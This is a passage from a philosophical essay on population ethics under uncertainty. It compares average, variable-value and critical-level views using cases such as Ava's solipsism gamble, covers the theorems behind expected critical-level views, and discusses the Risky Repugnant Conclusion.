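Maximising expected average welfare gives extreme weight to hypotheses on which few others exist. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* gives the extreme case of Ava, who takes one unit of welfare for herself rather than give others a million. Her credence in solipsism is one in a billion, and the ordinary hypothesis is that 10¹⁸ beings exist. Her own interests therefore get about a billion times the weight of anyone else's. On this view, she should take the one unit as long as her credence in solipsism exceeds about one in a trillion.

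The paper defends the one-in-a-billion figure by first assigning credence to broader possibilities. Experts agree so little about basic metaphysics that nobody should be more than 90% confident that common sense is broadly right. Perhaps 90% of the remaining credence should go to possibilities nobody has thought of, which leaves 1% for known alternatives. Solipsism is one of these and does not seem vastly less likely than the rest. In an informal social media survey of 32 people, the median credence among those who gave a single figure was 1%.

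Variable-value views reduce the problem but don't remove it. Valerie, an agent in the paper, uses a function that levels off at around a billion lives. If she believes there are 10²² beings, the same credence in solipsism makes her give her own interests about 10,000 times the weight of anyone else's. With the calibrated saturation size of 2.35 trillion, she would give them about five times the weight.

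Ignoring tiny probabilities would solve the problem of solipsism, but the same pattern appears at ordinary probabilities. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to a universe with 10²⁰ beings and a 99% chance to one with 10⁵⁰. The smaller universe, though less likely, contributes 10²⁸ times as much to the expected value of a fixed gain in welfare.

The gamble on a flourishing future has this structure too. Suppose the chance of success is 99%, and we can arrange for people now alive to receive a benefit only if humanity goes extinct, or the same benefit only if it flourishes. Although the first benefit is 99 times less likely to arrive, it raises the expected average about 8,400 times as much as the second, because far fewer people share the average if humanity dies out.

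One reply is that a person's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more people exist. If Ava multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the number of beings it implies, her credence in solipsism falls from 10⁻⁹ to about 10⁻²⁷, and helping others has the higher expected value. When she is uncertain about how many beings exist, this adjustment gives exactly the same ranking of her options as the ratio rule. But the same reasoning favours hypotheses with infinitely many people, on which no finite benefit would change the average.

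The reply also helps little with the choice about custody. None of the people who might live in the flourishing future could be facing that choice now, so our own existence is no evidence that the gamble will succeed.

### Why critical-level views fit expected value better

On a critical-level view, adding up each possible person's expected contribution gives the same answer as adding the contributions within each outcome and then taking the expectation. If the critical level is 3, a person with a 1% chance of living at welfare level 8 has an expected contribution of 0.05, however many others exist. Averages lack this property because the number of people we divide by is uncertain.

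Several theorems use this structure to support expected value. *Uncertainty and critical-level population principles* (Bossert, Donaldson and Blackorby, 1998) characterises critical-level views that maximise the expected sum of contributions. McCarthy and colleagues reach a similar result from a ranking of the prospects that a single person might face, an impartiality condition and Anteriority. If the ranking satisfies strong independence and has an ordinary expected-utility form, the best prospect has the highest expected total above a critical level, which is the value the ranking assigns to not existing.

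These arguments assume principles of expected utility that someone might question. In *Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*, Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) derive expected value instead of assuming it. One of their axioms is that one prospect is better than another if its outcome is at least as good in every state and better in some. Another is that it is better to give people who are certain to exist better chances when nobody else is affected, as in Bob's case. Together with some technical conditions and the assumption that any two certain outcomes can be compared, these axioms imply that prospects are ranked by their expected total of transformed welfare above a critical level.

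*Foundations of utilitarianism under risk and variable population* (Spears and Zuber, 2023) shows that, given some basic axioms, only expected critical-level views imply that it is better to give higher welfare to the possible people who are more likely to exist.

Defenders of the average view can reject the axiom about Bob because it excludes people like Ann from the comparison. The axiom is close to the separability they already deny. They can therefore keep their view despite the theorems, but they have no comparable derivation of the expected average.

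If people in custody have a welfare of 8, then on critical-level views the gamble is better than custody whenever its chance of success exceeds 0.1%, for any critical level below 8. If their welfare is 5 and the critical level is 3, the threshold is 0.04%. With a critical range from 3 to 6 and the same welfare of 5, the gamble is better if its chance of success is above 0.04%, and the two options are incomparable if it is below.

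### Almost certain disaster

This advice is still hard to accept, even on firmer foundations. On the total view, a gamble with a 0.2% chance of a flourishing future has twice the expected value of certain custody, yet it almost always ends in extinction. If the flourishing future contained 10⁵² lives, a chance of about one in 10³⁸ would be enough to make the gamble better on this view.

Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2023) prove in *Population ethics under risk* that every theory of this kind faces the problem if it ranks prospects by expected value and places no upper limit on how good a population can be. For any wonderful outcome and any terrible one, such a theory ranks some prospect that almost certainly leads to the terrible outcome above the certainty of the wonderful one. The proof only requires a third outcome good enough to make up for its low probability.

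Average views and critical-level views with a positive critical level avoid the original Repugnant Conclusion, but they can lead to the Risky Repugnant Conclusion. That is, they can favour a prospect that almost certainly produces a vast population with lives barely worth living over a guaranteed population of excellent lives.

The total view has a corresponding problem with suffering. If the choice is between a billion years of good custody and a gamble with a 1% chance of the flourishing future and a 99% chance of a billion years of custody at welfare −8, the total view favours the gamble, as does a critical-level view with c at 3. The expected average favours it only if the chance of success exceeds 99.9%.

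On the average view, a small chance of the flourishing future beats certain custody only if the lives in that future would be exceptionally good. A 1% chance would be enough if its people had a welfare of just over 601, but at welfare 8 no increase in their number would make it enough. A limit on individual welfare would therefore protect the average view from the Risky Repugnant Conclusion. The total and critical-level views would need either limits on both individual welfare and population size or a ceiling on the value of outcomes. Arrhenius and Stefánsson are sceptical of such ceilings, but say their results may be a reason to reconsider.

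Another response is to give less weight to unlikely good outcomes, as the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk allows. If we square the chance of success before multiplying it by the gain, the total view's break-even chance rises from 0.1% to 3.2%. This is still far below the average view's break-even chance, which rises from 99.88% to 99.94%.

Nor does uncertainty remove the older conflicts in population ethics. Arrhenius and Stefánsson start from three conditions that no ranking of certain outcomes can satisfy together:

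- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
- Enough extra people can always make up for a slight loss of welfare.
- Some population of excellent lives is at least as good as any number of lives barely worth living.

Repeating the slight losses leads from excellent lives to lives barely worth living, which contradicts the third condition. The contradiction can also arise when outcomes are uncertain, as they are in every real choice. Suppose a coin decides the result, and tails leads to the same population whichever option we choose. If an option that is at least as good on heads and no worse on tails must be at least as good overall, then the prospects rank in the same order as their results on heads, so the contradiction still follows.
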